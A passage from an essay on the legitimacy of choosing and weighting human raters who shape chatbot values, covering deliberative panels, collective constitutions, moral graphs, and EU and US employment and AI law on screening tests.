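A government needs a special justification for its power because it can fine or imprison people who break laws they voted against. A rater, by contrast, is applying for a job. Employers routinely prefer better-qualified applicants, and a rejected applicant loses income but not citizenship. Estlund's objection therefore has little force against hiring a pharmacist to check answers about drugs, since the job gives the pharmacist no authority over anyone.

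The people with a complaint about legitimacy are mostly the users, who didn't choose the raters but may get answers about abortion or assisted dying that are shaped by the raters' moral views. An unhappy user can often switch to another chatbot, which citizens can't easily do with their government. But switching won't help if every company uses the same maturity test, or if a school or a benefits office has chosen the chatbot for everyone.

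Giving raters equal votes wouldn't solve this problem either. When about 40 contractors shaped an OpenAI model in 2022, a user in Brazil would have had no vote even if the contractors had all had equal influence. One vote per rater is democratic only if the raters represent the people affected. A company therefore doesn't become more democratic by rejecting maturity scores if it continues to hire whoever its suppliers can find.

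Some philosophers doubt that companies need a democratic mandate. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that wide public participation takes a lot of people's time, overlaps with existing institutions and can overlook its own moral problems. He would rather make the public bodies that regulate AI more democratic. His objections are a good reason not to consult the public about minor decisions. But laws leave companies much freedom over how their chatbots discuss contested subjects, so someone still has to decide whose moral views will guide those discussions.

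### Panels, advisers and wiser values

A company can use expertise without giving experts extra votes. In a deliberative panel, the organisers draw a representative group by lot and give its members balanced information. The members question experts, talk in small groups and then vote. The experts can correct mistakes and explain consequences, but they don't decide.

Ireland used such a panel before changing its abortion law. In 2017, 99 citizens and a judge as chair heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several weekends, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. A panel can therefore reach conclusions close to the public's even after learning much more than most voters, although one case can't show how often this happens.

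Deliberation has its own inequalities. People who accept an invitation to give up several weekends may differ from those who decline, and confident speakers may sway the others. Deliberation is also too slow for rating thousands of answers. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a quicker approach in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). A language model read group members' written opinions, drafted statements they might all support, and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But a company that used a model like this to decide how AI systems should behave would need to check that the model wasn't steering the result.

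A panel can write general principles instead of rating individual answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried something similar in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, without discussing them as a group. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with the most support. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Coyne describes the AI in this approach as extending the judgments of a representative body instead of its designers' judgments. The public then influences every answer the rules cover, although the company still decides how to turn votes into rules.

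Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman took a different route in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked participants which values were wiser, without ranking the participants themselves. Their method has four main steps:

1. A chatbot asks someone how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and keeps asking what matters to them about it.
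2. It summarises their answer as a value, described by the things a person would pay attention to when making the choice.
3. Other participants read a story about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser.
4. If enough of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values that end up with the most support from these arrows count as the wisest for that kind of question.

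The result is called a moral graph. For example, one participant might want the AI to help a frightened girl obey her parents, and another might want it to help her work out whom she can safely talk to. If most participants see moving from the first value to the second as a gain in wisdom, the second ranks higher. This resembles a developmental sequence, but the participants judge which steps are advances, one situation at a time. A participant doesn't need a high maturity score for their value to be influential.

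The researchers tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without the researchers deciding in advance who was an expert.

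These results are encouraging about fairness, but they don't show that a chatbot trained on the graph would give better advice. A language model wrote the summaries and stories, so it may have made some values sound wiser than others. The method also relies on people agreeing about what counts as wiser, and a devout minority could be outvoted, as in any other vote. The team's later paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for applying similar ideas to institutions as well as AI models, but it sets out a research programme and doesn't settle whether such a chatbot would give better advice.

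### What European law requires

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*). A competent reviewer who isn't allowed to overrule the system would not meet this standard. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that supervisors can understand their limits, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, and override or stop them.

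Neither article mentions psychological maturity or prescribes a test of competence. An employer could use a maturity test in selection, but a high score wouldn't show that someone understood the system they were supervising. These duties also don't cover raters who compare draft answers while a company is training a model, because they aren't supervising a high-risk system in use.

The duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff about AI.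 Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

An AI program that scored maturity tests for hiring would probably be a high-risk system itself, because the Act lists software for evaluating job candidates. From December 2027, a company using one would need a competent person to supervise the scoring. According to the European Commission, the company would also have to tell applicants that the system was helping to make decisions about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work.

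EU equality law applies to tests with unequal pass rates. An apparently neutral test can be indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief at a disadvantage. The employer then has to show that the test serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A company would struggle to show that a maturity test is necessary if a short sample of the work predicted performance better and excluded fewer people. These rules also protect many freelancers. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied them to a self-employed video editor who lost work with Polish public television after posting a music video in support of same-sex couples.

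### What American law requires

The main American law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It doesn't cover political views, so a conservative who lost points for being conservative would have no claim under it, though some states offer more protection.

As JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) explains, the rule against tests that produce unequal results without justification comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into law. The power company had required a high-school diploma and good scores on two general ability tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to the work.

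Under the law Congress passed in 1991, a disparate-impact case has three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a particular test has a much lower pass rate for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less unequal results, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

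For the first stage, federal agencies have generally used a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of a problem (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the earlier example, a cut-off admitted 20% of Group A and 9% of Group B, a ratio of 0.45, far below 0.8. Choosing people directly for the number of dangerous answers they caught would have admitted 20% and 17%, a ratio of about 0.85. The company couldn't fix the first result by giving Group B a lower cut-off, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

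In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) raises the central issue of whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. A company using a maturity test would find her question hard to answer, since no known study links raters' maturity scores to the quality of their ratings.

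The federal government has become much less willing to bring such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. In June 2026, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines pushed employers towards racial discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion includes aptitude tests among its examples of acceptable tools. Applicants must prove that the test directly caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative that produces less unequal results.

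A maturity test would be much easier to defend by this standard, but the defence might still fail. A work sample that predicted performance at least as well, with a smaller gap between groups, is the kind of alternative that applicants have to find under the opinion.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, and says defendants will probably use the department's arguments in future cases. Former leaders of the enforcement agencies object that the Supreme Court has upheld the disparate-impact rule for decades. They add that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

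The EEOC is also withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action on their main provisions in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the agency as close to acting after it sent the proposal to the White House for review, but the withdrawal does not appear to have been final by early December. The federal government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed tests. For private employers, liability comes from the statute and will outlast the guidelines, as Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses, so applicants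 can still sue even if the EEOC won't.

Many raters may fall outside this protection. Title VII covers employees and job applicants, but generally not independent contractors. To decide who is a contractor, courts look at how much control the company has over the person's work, not just at what the contract calls them. Title VII also doesn't protect a Filipino citizen who works from Manila for an American company.

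Weighting is harder to challenge than selection. A rater whose judgments count half as much as a colleague's, but who gets the same pay and hours, may have lost nothing that employment law protects. An American company might therefore be able to legally reduce the influence of low-scoring raters without telling them or its users.
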